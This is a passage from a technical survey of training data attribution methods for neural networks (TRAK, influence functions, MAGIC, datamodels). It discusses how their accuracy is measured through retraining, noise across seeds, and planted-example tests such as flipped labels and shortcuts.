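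- TRAK score from one model: φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p)

Here φ(x) and φ(z) are the compressed gradients of the output, Φ is the table of those gradients for all training examples, and p is the model's probability for z's correct label. The middle term replaces the inverse Hessian, and the factor 1 − p restores a form of the low-loss penalty. TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets, then shrinks the scores towards zero, setting the smallest to exactly zero.

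The table shows LDS for three tasks and, in brackets, the number of trained models each method used. In the QNLI task, BERT, an early language model, predicts whether a sentence answers a question.

| | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |
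| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |

TRAK clearly beats the other methods that need few models. Datamodels can beat TRAK, but only with many more training runs than in the table. The comparison slightly favours TRAK, because Park and colleagues chose how strongly to shrink its scores by maximising LDS on a set of trained models.

None of these figures is high. A correlation of 0.27 means the predicted ranks account for roughly 7% of the variation in the actual ranks, although some of the rest is random variation that no method could predict. With 100 networks, TRAK reached 0.355 on CIFAR-10.

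Park and colleagues also tested renormalized TracIn, which divides out the lengths of the gradients. Its LDS was generally indistinguishable from that of ordinary TracIn, so the change didn't noticeably improve predictions of what retrained models would do, although it helped in the class tests of Hanawa and colleagues.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*MAGIC* (2025) later reported much higher figures in a more favourable setting. Its method, which differentiates through the whole training run, had an LDS near 1.0 when the retrained models lacked a random 1% of the data, while competing methods often stayed below 0.4. MAGIC's LDS fell when the models lacked 20%, because its scores describe the effects of small changes to the training data, and the effects of larger changes are no longer linear.

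Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, built software for several attribution methods and repeated part of this work. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they retrained it 400 times and computed the LDS for 50 test texts:

| Method | How it approximates the effect of an example | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
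| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at one checkpoint, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Similar, but with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

A ranking within one such table is more informative than a comparison between tables. TRAK's figures come from models trained on half their data, and most of those models were trained from scratch, not fine-tuned. The score of 0.983 shows that training examples' effects on a neural network can be almost perfectly additive in some settings, so the other three methods' low scores on GPT-2 come from their approximations.

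### Three examples out of fifty thousand

LDS evaluates the scores of all training examples together, but a user sees only the top few. A method can do well on the full set and badly on the top few, or the reverse. Suppose the effects of training photographs on a test photograph add up. Three training photographs each raise the output by 10 units, and the other 49,997 have positive or negative effects with a standard deviation of 0.1.

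The contribution of a group of photographs to the variation between random halves depends on the sum of their squared effects, which is 3 × 10² = 300 for the three strong photographs and about 500 for all the others. A method that scores the three correctly and gives the others zero would have a correlation of √(300/800), or about 0.6, with the true outputs, while a method that scores the others correctly and gives the three zero would reach √(500/800), or about 0.8. The second method would score higher on LDS, although its display would omit the three photographs that mattered most.

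It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *LoRIF* compares LDS with a test called tail-patch, which trains the finished model for one more step on the k highest-scoring examples and measures how much more probable the test text becomes. Except for representation similarity, methods with a higher LDS generally did better on tail-patch too, which suggests that the two abilities usually go together. However, tail-patch adds training on the examples instead of removing them, so it can't show that the model needed them.

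Removing the top k examples and retraining tests the display directly. Write Tₖ(x) for the k examples with the highest scores for x, and let f rise with the model's confidence:

- Top-k effect: f(x; S) − f(x; S∖Tₖ(x))

This effect should be compared with the effect of removing k random examples, preferably from the same class. The test takes a lot of computation because each method has its own set to remove for each test photograph. Park and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. They used 100 image-caption pairs, three methods and ten training runs per set, which comes to 3,000 runs for a single value of k.

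CLIP measures how well an image fits a caption by the cosine between their representations. Removing the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest (less than 0.5% of the training data) lowered this cosine by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

An experimenter interested in a whole set of test questions can use one removal for all of them. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to score every token. They then retrained it without the top 10% of tokens, and its loss on a set of biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The result supports the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't show that the top three tokens explain any particular answer.

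Three training photographs will usually be too few to explain a prediction, if the explanation must be a set whose removal would change the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues took 300 random test photographs from CIFAR-10 and searched, for each one, for the smallest set of training photographs whose removal would make retrained networks get it wrong on average. They found a set of 250 or fewer for about half of the test photographs (they give fewer than 200 in the paper's introduction), and a set of fewer than 40 for 20%. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of the sets. The search relied on datamodel weights and could have missed smaller sets, but the best of the other methods they tried needed more than 600 photographs to flip 20% of the predictions.

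### Redundant examples

Additivity fails most clearly when training examples can replace one another. Suppose the training data contains ten near copies from the earlier example of the cat whose owner took a series of photographs. The model gets the test photograph right if it was trained on at least one copy and wrong otherwise, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

A datamodel gives each of the ten copies a weight equal to its average effect over random subsets of the training data. A copy makes a difference only if the other nine are absent. When each subset contains half the data, this happens in about 0.2% of cases (0.5⁹), so the ten weights add up to about 2% of the true effect of removing all the copies. When each subset contains a tenth of the data, it happens in about 39% of cases (0.9⁹), and the weights add up to almost four times the true effect.

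LDS with random halves would rarely detect that the prediction depends entirely on the ten copies. A random half omits all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so there is a 91% chance that each of 100 subsets contains at least one copy. The output would then be the same whether a subset contained one copy or eight. A method that gave the copies high scores would predict differences that never appear, so it would get a lower LDS than a method that ignored them.

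Ilyas and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. When a model is trained on most of the data, enough similar planes always remain, so each gets little weight even if their total effect is large. They recommend smaller training subsets for predictions that rest on large groups of examples. Larger subsets suit unusual photographs that depend on a few training examples, because small subsets spread the credit over too many others.

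A formula that allows for joint effects, such as a term that applies only if two examples are both absent, could do better than a sum. But *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different formulas of this kind can produce identical scores for the individual examples. LDS uses only those scores, so it gives such formulas the same result. Testing each formula's prediction for a whole subset avoids this limitation, but a display of single photographs still can't show a joint effect.

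### Similarity under a removal test

A low LDS doesn't refute a similarity explanation, because the explanation isn't a claim about what happens when training examples are removed. To include representation similarity in their comparison, Park and colleagues had to turn it into a prediction about influence. They took the dot product of the last-layer representations and made it positive if the labels matched and negative if they didn't. They write that heuristic methods such as this one "often yield qualitatively compelling results", but found that these methods couldn't meaningfully predict retrained models' outputs.

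*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports similar results for models that generate images. It uses the similarity of pixels or CLIP representations to predict how the quality and variety of generated images change when a model trains on data from only some contributors. Across three data sets and three versions of the similarity score, the LDS ranged from −0.20 to 0.19 when each model trained on data from a quarter of the contributors, and more than half of the values were negative. These tests measure how whole contributors affect overall quality, so they provide less evidence about which training images influenced a single output.

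Similarity and influence overlap. Removing CLIP's nearest neighbours had some effect on the match between image and caption, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the training photographs with the largest datamodel weights tend to look like the test photograph. A row of images chosen by retraining 300,000 networks may therefore look much like a row of nearest neighbours. But in one example from Park and colleagues, the nearest neighbour in CLIP's representation was an image of a polar bear with a negative TRAK score. The explanation's caption could correctly call that image similar, but calling it a reason for the match would contradict TRAK's estimate. Retraining without the image would test that estimate.

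## How reliable retraining is as a standard

When an experimenter retrains a network without one training example, the prediction changes partly because the example is missing and partly because training is random. A network starts from random parameters and sees the data in random order, in small groups called batches. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, which can differ substantially and give the same cat photograph different losses. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), which compares 100 seeds for each model and task, reports that the seed affects more parts of training in deep networks such as BERT than in simpler classifiers.

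### An effect smaller than the noise

Suppose that removing one cat photograph raises the loss on the test photograph by 0.01 on average, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. An experimenter trains one network with the cat photograph and one without it, using different seeds. The difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, which is seven times the effect. If the losses are normally distributed, there is a 44% chance that the helpful cat photograph looks harmful.

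Averaging over many pairs of runs reduces the noise. Assume that all runs are independent and that the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of pairs needed is:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05² / 0.01² ≈ 393

Measuring the effect of one training photograph this way takes 786 training runs. The runs would take just under four hours with small CIFAR-10 networks that train in 17 seconds, like those of Ilyas and colleagues, but nobody could do this for a large language model.

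Using the same seed for both runs in a pair reduces the number of pairs needed if the two networks stay alike. If their losses have a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs are enough. Larger effects reduce the number even more, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A group of photographs whose removal raises the loss by 0.1 needs only about four pairs.

Noise does the most damage when the experimenter uses retraining to search for influential examples. If 50,000 networks are each trained once without a different photograph, and none of the photographs has any effect, the losses will still vary. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will typically be about 4.2 standard deviations, or 0.21, above the average. Even if one photograph had a real effect of 0.01, it would have almost no chance of standing out, and chance would determine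 which three photographs ranked as "most influential".

### The dispute over fragile influence functions

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether influence functions fail in deep networks or whether the retraining experiments that tested them were at fault. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. It had one hidden layer of five units and classified the 150 flowers in the Iris data into three species from their measurements. They removed the most important training flowers one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell as the networks became deeper or wider, for example from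 0.82 to 0.56 when the width rose from 8 to 50 units.

They then tested larger image networks, using the test photograph with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each, they removed the 40 training photographs with the highest influence scores, one at a time, and each time retrained briefly from the existing parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly from the smallest to the deepest.

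| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test photograph and 40 removals, so small differences mean little, but the decline with depth is clear. The correlation also varies with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 across digits for the small network. Weight decay helped less consistently than the Iris result suggests. It raised LeNet's correlation on the hardest MNIST digit from 0.12 to 0.51, but lowered ResNet18's on the hardest CIFAR-10 photograph from 0.69 to 0.42.

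On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test photographs were below 0.15. To check whether retraining was a reliable standard, Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through the data without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test photograph and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of this size can be much larger than the effect of removing one training photograph, so the low correlations on ImageNet are weak evidence about influence functions. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of training examples instead.

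In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and they attribute the earlier decline to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. On larger datasets, their results agreed with those of Basu and colleagues. Across ten repetitions with MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small network on MNIST.

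They blame the test for these failures. In two cases, the Spearman correlation was about 0.85, although the predicted losses matched the actual ones well in one case and badly in the other. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left the region where the influence function describes it. The weight removed with each example also shrinks as the dataset grows, from 1/150 for Iris to 1/60,000 for MNIST, so the true effect of a single example approaches zero.

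Epifano and colleagues conclude that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That is fair, but because of the same flaws, a high correlation in such a test isn't good evidence of accuracy either.

### Retraining disagrees with itself

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether retraining gives consistent results across random seeds. They used two small tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones and the letter A from B, each with about 800 to 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples. They removed each training example in turn and retrained with the same seed each time, which gave the leave-one-out effect of every training example on every test example. They then repeated everything with other seeds and compared the results.

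When only the starting parameters changed, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.037 for digits and 0.004 for letters. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 19% of their training examples for digits and 12% for letters, compared with the 10% expected if the runs ranked the examples independently. So results obtained by using the same seed within each pair of runs did not carry over to another seed.

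Their remedy is to average the scores over many models with different starting parameters and data orders. To test it, they formed two separate sets of 20 models and correlated the average scores from one set with those from the other:

| Spearman correlation | Digits, single models | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single models | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
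| Influence function | 0.035 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 0.746 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.896 | 0.991 | 0.834 | 0.953 |

Averaging made TracIn and the gradient cosine more stable but barely helped leave-one-out retraining, possibly because 20 models are too few. As a rough estimate, if scores from single models correlate at r and their noise is independent, averages of k models correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.01, averages of 20 models correlate at only 0.17, and a correlation of 0.9 would take about 890 models.

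These tasks may exaggerate the problem. The classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, so most test losses were probably tiny, and removing one example could hardly change them.

The high correlations for the gradient cosine don't show that its scores are right, because a pixel search that ignores the model would correlate perfectly. Karthikeyan and Søgaard reject leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard and propose testing methods on poisoned training data, where the experimenter adds the examples that cause the model's behavior.

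### Attribution as a distribution

If an example's effect differs from run to run, a single number can't describe it. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats the effect as a random quantity. Each training run, with or without the example, produces one model from a distribution of possible models, so the leave-one-out effect has a mean and a variance.

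They kept the datasets small so that they could study every pair of training and test examples. One experiment used 150 training digits from three classes and 900 test digits, which gives 135,000 pairs. Another used 500 training and 500 test photographs from CIFAR-10, which gives 250,000 pairs. They trained a small network ten times on all the data and ten times with each training example removed in turn. They saved the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models trained on all the data and 50 for each removed example.

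For each pair they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the example had no effect. When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photographs, far above the usual limit of 0.05. When only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. The starting parameters were therefore the larger source of noise. For a vision transformer, a larger type of network, the average was 0.79 on digits even when only the batches varied.

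These p-values are only a rough guide. The test treats all 2,500 differences between the 50 models trained with an example and the 50 trained without it as independent, which makes it underestimate the noise. It also doesn't account for the starting parameters that runs with and without the example shared, which can make it overestimate the noise. In a well-calibrated test, pure noise would give an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 0.69 suggests that not accounting for the shared parameters had a considerable effect.

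Most effects of single training examples are hard to tell from noise. This finding doesn't depend on exact p-values, since it agrees with the near-zero correlations of Karthikeyan and Søgaard. In most of their experiments, Nguyen, Seo and Oh also found rare pairs of training and test examples with a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for these pairs.

They warn against methods whose scores vary less than the effect they are supposed to estimate. When the starting parameters varied in the digit experiments, the gradient cosine had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for leave-one-out retraining, which they call overconfident. In the digit experiment they examined most closely, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average effect of retraining. The scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example,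 so the methods seem to estimate a small local change to the model instead of the effect of a new training run.

### A different question for influence functions

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than leave-one-out retraining. The PBRF describes how the trained network would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

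Write θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped, θ for candidate new parameters, and yᵢ(θ) for the network's output on training example i. For the removal of z, the PBRF gives the θ that minimises:

- (1/n) Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight line that touches the loss curve at the old output:

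- D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − L′(yˢ)(y − yˢ)

For the loss ½(y − t)², where t is the label, this simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which depends only on the distance from the old prediction yˢ and not on the label. The second term in the PBRF rewards a higher loss on z, and the third, with strength λ, keeps the parameters near their old values.

A small example shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. A model predicts the same number, θ, for everyone, and its training labels are 2, 4 and 9. Full training would lead to the mean, 5, but training stopped early at 3. Retraining to the end without the 9 also leads to 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The 9 seems to have no effect, because the extra training and the removal cancel out. With λ = 0, the PBRF minimises ½(θ − 3)² − (1/6)(θ − 9)², which gives θ = 0, so removing the 9 lowers the prediction by 3. The influence function, which uses the slope and curvature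 at the old parameters, predicts a drop of 2.

Bae and colleagues divide the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: Retraining from new random parameters can lead to a different solution than continuing from the trained ones.
- Proximity gap: To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a number λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the old parameters.
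- Non-convergence gap: If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- Linearisation error: The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Solver error: Programs only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

They call the first three "gaps" because these come from asking a different question, while the last two are mistakes in answering that question. In the toy example, linearisation error accounts for the difference between a drop of 2 and a drop of 3. This error is large because the removed example was a third of the data.

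The researchers deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several networks and measured how much each part changed the network's outputs. All five parts were small in logistic regression, but the three gaps dominated in the neural networks, which included image classifiers and a small language model. The table shows the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and three possible standards on MNIST.

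| Network | Retraining from the original random parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.23 when the true value is zero, so the correlations in the first column can't be distinguished from zero. Those in the last column are much higher, although LeNet's is only 0.52.

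The results are also relevant to the dispute about fragility. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the five parts, and found that wider networks had less linearisation error. They also found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave different results, whereas Basu and colleagues had found that the two agreed well.

Later work has adopted this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to justify applying influence functions to language models that haven't converged, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the usual damped formula the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true for a tiny change in an example's weight, but using the formula to estimate the effect of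 removing the whole example still introduces linearisation error.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace retraining for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is also a good standard for checking whether a program computes influence functions correctly, because it starts from the trained network rather than a new random start. But a high correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF doesn't show that the estimates predict what would have happened if the model had been trained without a particular example. For the simple network in the table, the estimates matched the PBRF almost perfectly but were practically useless for predicting the results of retraining from scratch.

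### This model or the average model

Someone who asks why a hospital's classifier gave a certain diagnosis wants to know about the classifier the hospital uses. A researcher who asks whether a data set teaches classifiers a bad habit wants to know about classifiers trained on it in general. If s is the seed, the corresponding effects of removing z are:

- This model: L(x; S∖{z}, s) − L(x; S, s), for the seed used in training
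- Average model: the mean of that difference over all seeds s

Datamodels, TRAK and LDS average the outputs of several retrained networks. Bareeva and colleagues' quanda software explains a single model and doesn't average attributions over several.

The two answers can be very different. Suppose that removing a cat photograph raises the loss by 0.20 with half of the seeds and lowers it by 0.18 with the other half. The average effect is only 0.01, even though the removal changes the loss by at least 0.18 with every seed.

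When one model is retrained without a photograph, its loss may change for reasons that have little to do with what the photograph shows, because the removal can also change which examples share a batch from then on. Nguyen, Seo and Oh avoid regrouping the batches by leaving the example in place and giving it zero weight in the loss. Even then, a small disturbance early in training could grow. A useful control is to remove other photographs one at a time, using the same seed. If the loss changes just as much without a random truck as without the displayed cat, the change is not evidence that the cat in particular explains the prediction.

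### Exact answers for one run

*MAGIC* computes how one training run responds to its data. With the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, the whole run is a long but definite calculation. Give every training example a weight w, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. The final loss on the test photograph is then a function of all the weights, and the method differentiates this function through every training step:

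- Predicted rise in loss without example i: −∂L(x; w)/∂wᵢ, with all weights at 1

This doesn't assume that training has converged or require an inverse Hessian, both of which cause trouble for the influence function. Besides near-perfect LDS for small removals, *MAGIC* reports something LDS alone couldn't show: for one randomly chosen test example in each setting, the predictions matched the test loss almost exactly in absolute terms.

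The derivative is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight. The tests of full removal used groups of examples, so they support the scores of single examples only indirectly. But an experimenter could check a displayed example by repeating the training run without it.

The method needs access to the training run. Quirke and colleagues note that users of models such as Llama, whose developers release only the final parameters, can apply it only to their own fine-tuning. The method also has to recover intermediate states of the run while working backwards, which their software can do with computation proportional to the number of steps N and storage proportional to √N. They recommend this type of method when the precise order of the influential examples matters, as it does for a display of the top three.

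Even an exact score for one run describes only that run. Quirke and colleagues, citing work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, suggest averaging over several runs to increase accuracy. The average describes what training typically produces rather than one particular model, so whether it is an improvement depends on what the user wants to know.

### Changes that an average can hide

Attribution can also target the whole distribution of outputs across random seeds, as Nguyen, Seo and Oh began to do. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) cites an October 2025 paper named for this approach, *Distributional Training Data Attribution: What Do Influence Functions Sample?*

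The average can miss important changes. Suppose networks trained with a certain photograph always give the label "cat" a probability of 0.70. Without the photograph, half give "cat" 0.95, and the other half give "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.55. The average for "cat" is still 0.70, but half of the networks now answer "dog". A distributional test would compare how often the networks answer "cat" with and without the photograph.

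Such a test also needs many runs. With 50 networks in each group, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a shift of less than about 20 points.

### Evidence for one displayed photograph

Suppose a display shows three training photographs of cats, and its designer claims that the first one made the classifier more confident. One retraining run with a new seed can't support this claim, because any change in confidence may come from the seed. A high LDS can't support it either, because LDS evaluates sums over thousands of examples. The designer can support it by retraining with the same seed and comparing the effect of removing the displayed photograph with the effects of removing each of 99 photographs chosen at random. If removing the displayed photograph raises the loss the most, luck alone would produce that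 result with a probability of 1%. A *MAGIC* score can replace retraining where tests have shown that it accurately predicts the effects of removals.

If the designer claims instead that classifiers trained on these data generally rely on the photograph, the evidence has to come from new training runs with many seeds. A designer who picks the three photographs with the largest measured effects and then reports those same measurements will overstate the effects, because photographs whose measurements were inflated by noise are more likely to be picked.

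Agreement with the PBRF supports the narrower claim that adjusting this network slightly away from the photograph would make it less confident about the test image. That may be all a developer needs to look for labelling mistakes, but it doesn't show that the network would have been less confident if it had been trained without the photograph.

Testing the three photographs separately requires a stricter threshold for each, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. With the effect of 0.01 and noise of 0.05 from the first calculation, the stricter threshold raises the number of independent pairs needed from 393 to about 524 per photograph. If the three effects add up to 0.03, a test that removes all three photographs at once needs only about 44 pairs. The result would support the display as a set but would not show which of the three cats mattered.

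## Training sets built so that the right examples are known

Measuring the effect of one training example, such as a cat photograph, can take hundreds of training runs because the effect is small compared with the noise. An experimenter can instead change the training data so that a known set of examples teaches the model a known behavior, with an effect much larger than the noise. After confirming that the model has the behavior, the experimenter counts how many of those examples an explanation method ranks near the top. This usually takes only one or two training runs.

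The experimenter needs to confirm that the model learned to use the planted feature. If the experimenter pastes yellow squares into some of the cat photographs and the model ignores the squares, a method is correct not to retrieve those photographs, but the test would count this as a failure. To check, the experimenter can add a yellow square to a photograph of a dog. The model should label it "cat", and a second model trained on the same photographs without squares should not. Hammoudeh and Lowd included a control like this second model in their experiment with handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros at close to chance.

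### Counting the hits

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 10 of them are planted, and a method puts 8 of the 10 among its 50 highest-scoring examples. Two measures describe this result:

- Precision at 50, the share of retrieved examples that are planted: 8/50 = 16%
- Recall at 50, the share of planted examples that the method retrieved: 8/10 = 80%

A random ranking would have an average of 50 × 10/1,000 = 0.5 planted examples in its top 50, for a precision of 1% and a recall of 5%. The precision of 16% is close to the maximum of 20%, which a ranking would reach if all 10 planted examples were in its top 50.

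Neither measure depends on the order within the top 50. Average precision does. It takes the precision at the rank of each planted example and averages the results. If r₁ is the rank of the first planted example, r₂ that of the second and so on, then:

- Average precision = (1/10) Σ k/rₖ, summed over k from 1 to 10

Both methods in the table find 8 of the 10 planted examples. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one.

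| | Ranks of the planted examples | Recall at 50 | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 25, 40, 200, 500 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Method B | 43 to 50, 200, 500 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Random ranking | (varies) | 5% | 0.016 | 0.50 |

Methods A and B have almost the same AUC, but a display of three examples would include two planted ones with method A and none with method B. Bareeva and colleagues therefore use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, when planted examples are rare.

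The term "recall at k" has a second meaning in quanda's tests for language models, where it is the share of queries with at least one right example in the top k. By that definition, methods A and B would both score perfectly on this query.

### Flipped labels

The most common test, according to quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, is to find training examples with wrong labels. The experimenter changes the labels of, say, 10% of the training examples at random, trains a model and ranks the examples by self-influence, each example's score for its own loss. The idea is that a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" gets little support from the rest of the data, so the model can learn the wrong label only from that photograph.

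Setting x = z in the formulas for the common scores gives:

- Influence function: g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)
- Gradient dot product: ‖g(z)‖²
- Gradient cosine: 1 for every example

The gradient cosine did best in the class tests of Hanawa and colleagues, but it can't rank examples by self-influence. The dot product ranks them by the length of their gradients. In the earlier calculation, a mislabelled cat had a gradient 90 times as long as an ordinary cat's, so its self-influence is 90², or 8,100, times as large. The low-loss penalty, which kept the zeros out of the top five, helps here.

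For logistic regression with two classes and inputs of equal length, ranking by the dot product gives the same order as ranking by loss. Sorting the training examples by loss, without estimating influence, would therefore do just as well. In deeper networks the two orders can differ, but sorting by loss is still an obvious baseline.

One comparison suggests that this test doesn't separate methods well. *Integrated Influence* (2025) introduces an attribution method and tests it against others on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels flipped. The new method had the highest AUC, but the other methods' AUCs were similar.

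The result also depends on the training run. Nguyen, Seo and Oh changed 10% of the labels in sets of 150 digits and 500 photographs. They replaced each of these labels with the wrong one to which a model gave the highest probability, which is closer to a natural mistake than a random flip. They ranked the examples by self-influence in each of 50 trained models. The share of wrong labels found after inspecting a given part of the list varied widely from model to model, so a small lead in a comparison based on a single model may be due to chance.

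### A planted shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as the sofa in the cat photographs. To create one, Yolcu and colleagues altered about 3% of the training images, all from one class, in the same way. After training, they discarded the test images of that class, made the same change to all the others and kept those that the network now assigned to the class. The network had probably used the shortcut on these images, so a good method should rank an altered training image first.

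This selection can leave few images to test. The CIFAR-10 network largely resisted the alteration, and only 72 test images remained.

Yolcu and colleagues ran the mislabelling test on the same data sets. They added up the absolute scores that each training example received across all test images, instead of using self-influence. They rescaled the result so that it equals the AUC. The shortcut columns show the share of test images for which the top example had been altered.

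| Method | Flipped labels, MNIST | Shortcut, MNIST | Flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | Shortcut, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.030 | 0.977 | – | – |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 0.108 | 0.947 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Representer points | 0.499 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| DualView | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

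Gradient similarity compares gradients of the network's output for a class, not gradients of the loss, and divides by the length of the training example's gradient. The compressed version uses random projection to reduce the number of dimensions in the gradients. The other two methods retrain the network's last layer so that its output becomes a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Representer points does this with an ordinary classifier. DualView, Yolcu and colleagues' own method, uses a support vector machine, which gives most training examples a weight of zero.

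### Why the rankings reverse

On MNIST, the influence function is best at finding flipped labels and worst at finding the shortcut, while gradient similarity shows almost the opposite pattern. The main reason is probably that the methods treat loss differently. The influence function ranks examples with a high loss higher, as Yolcu and colleagues point out, and examples with flipped labels usually have a high loss. A network that has learned the shortcut has a low loss on images that contain it, so the influence function ranks those images lower.

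Gradient similarity does much worse than chance on flipped labels, so its ranking must contain information about them. Its score of 0.030 means that a flipped example outranks an ordinary one only 3% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give a score of 0.970, nearly as good as the influence function's. A 3 that the experimenter labelled "8" looks like the other 3s, but the method compares it through the output for "8", so it closely matches neither the 3s nor the 8s in the test data and ends up last. The score is high only when wrong labels come first, so a method that separates them equally well but puts them last gets a low score.

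The results for the shortcut on CIFAR-10 are much less certain than those for MNIST. With 72 test images, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the order of representer points, gradient similarity and DualView could easily change. Even the influence function's result of zero isn't clearly worse than chance, since random scores would also give zero in about 11% of such tests (0.97⁷²).

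DualView isn't the best method in any of these four comparisons, but it beats random scores in all of them, and Yolcu and colleagues recommend it for that consistency. Someone who only wants to explain predictions has little reason to care about flipped labels, and the mislabelling test produces a single ranking for the whole training set. The shortcut test is more relevant to them because it checks the top example for each prediction, which is what a user of the display would see.

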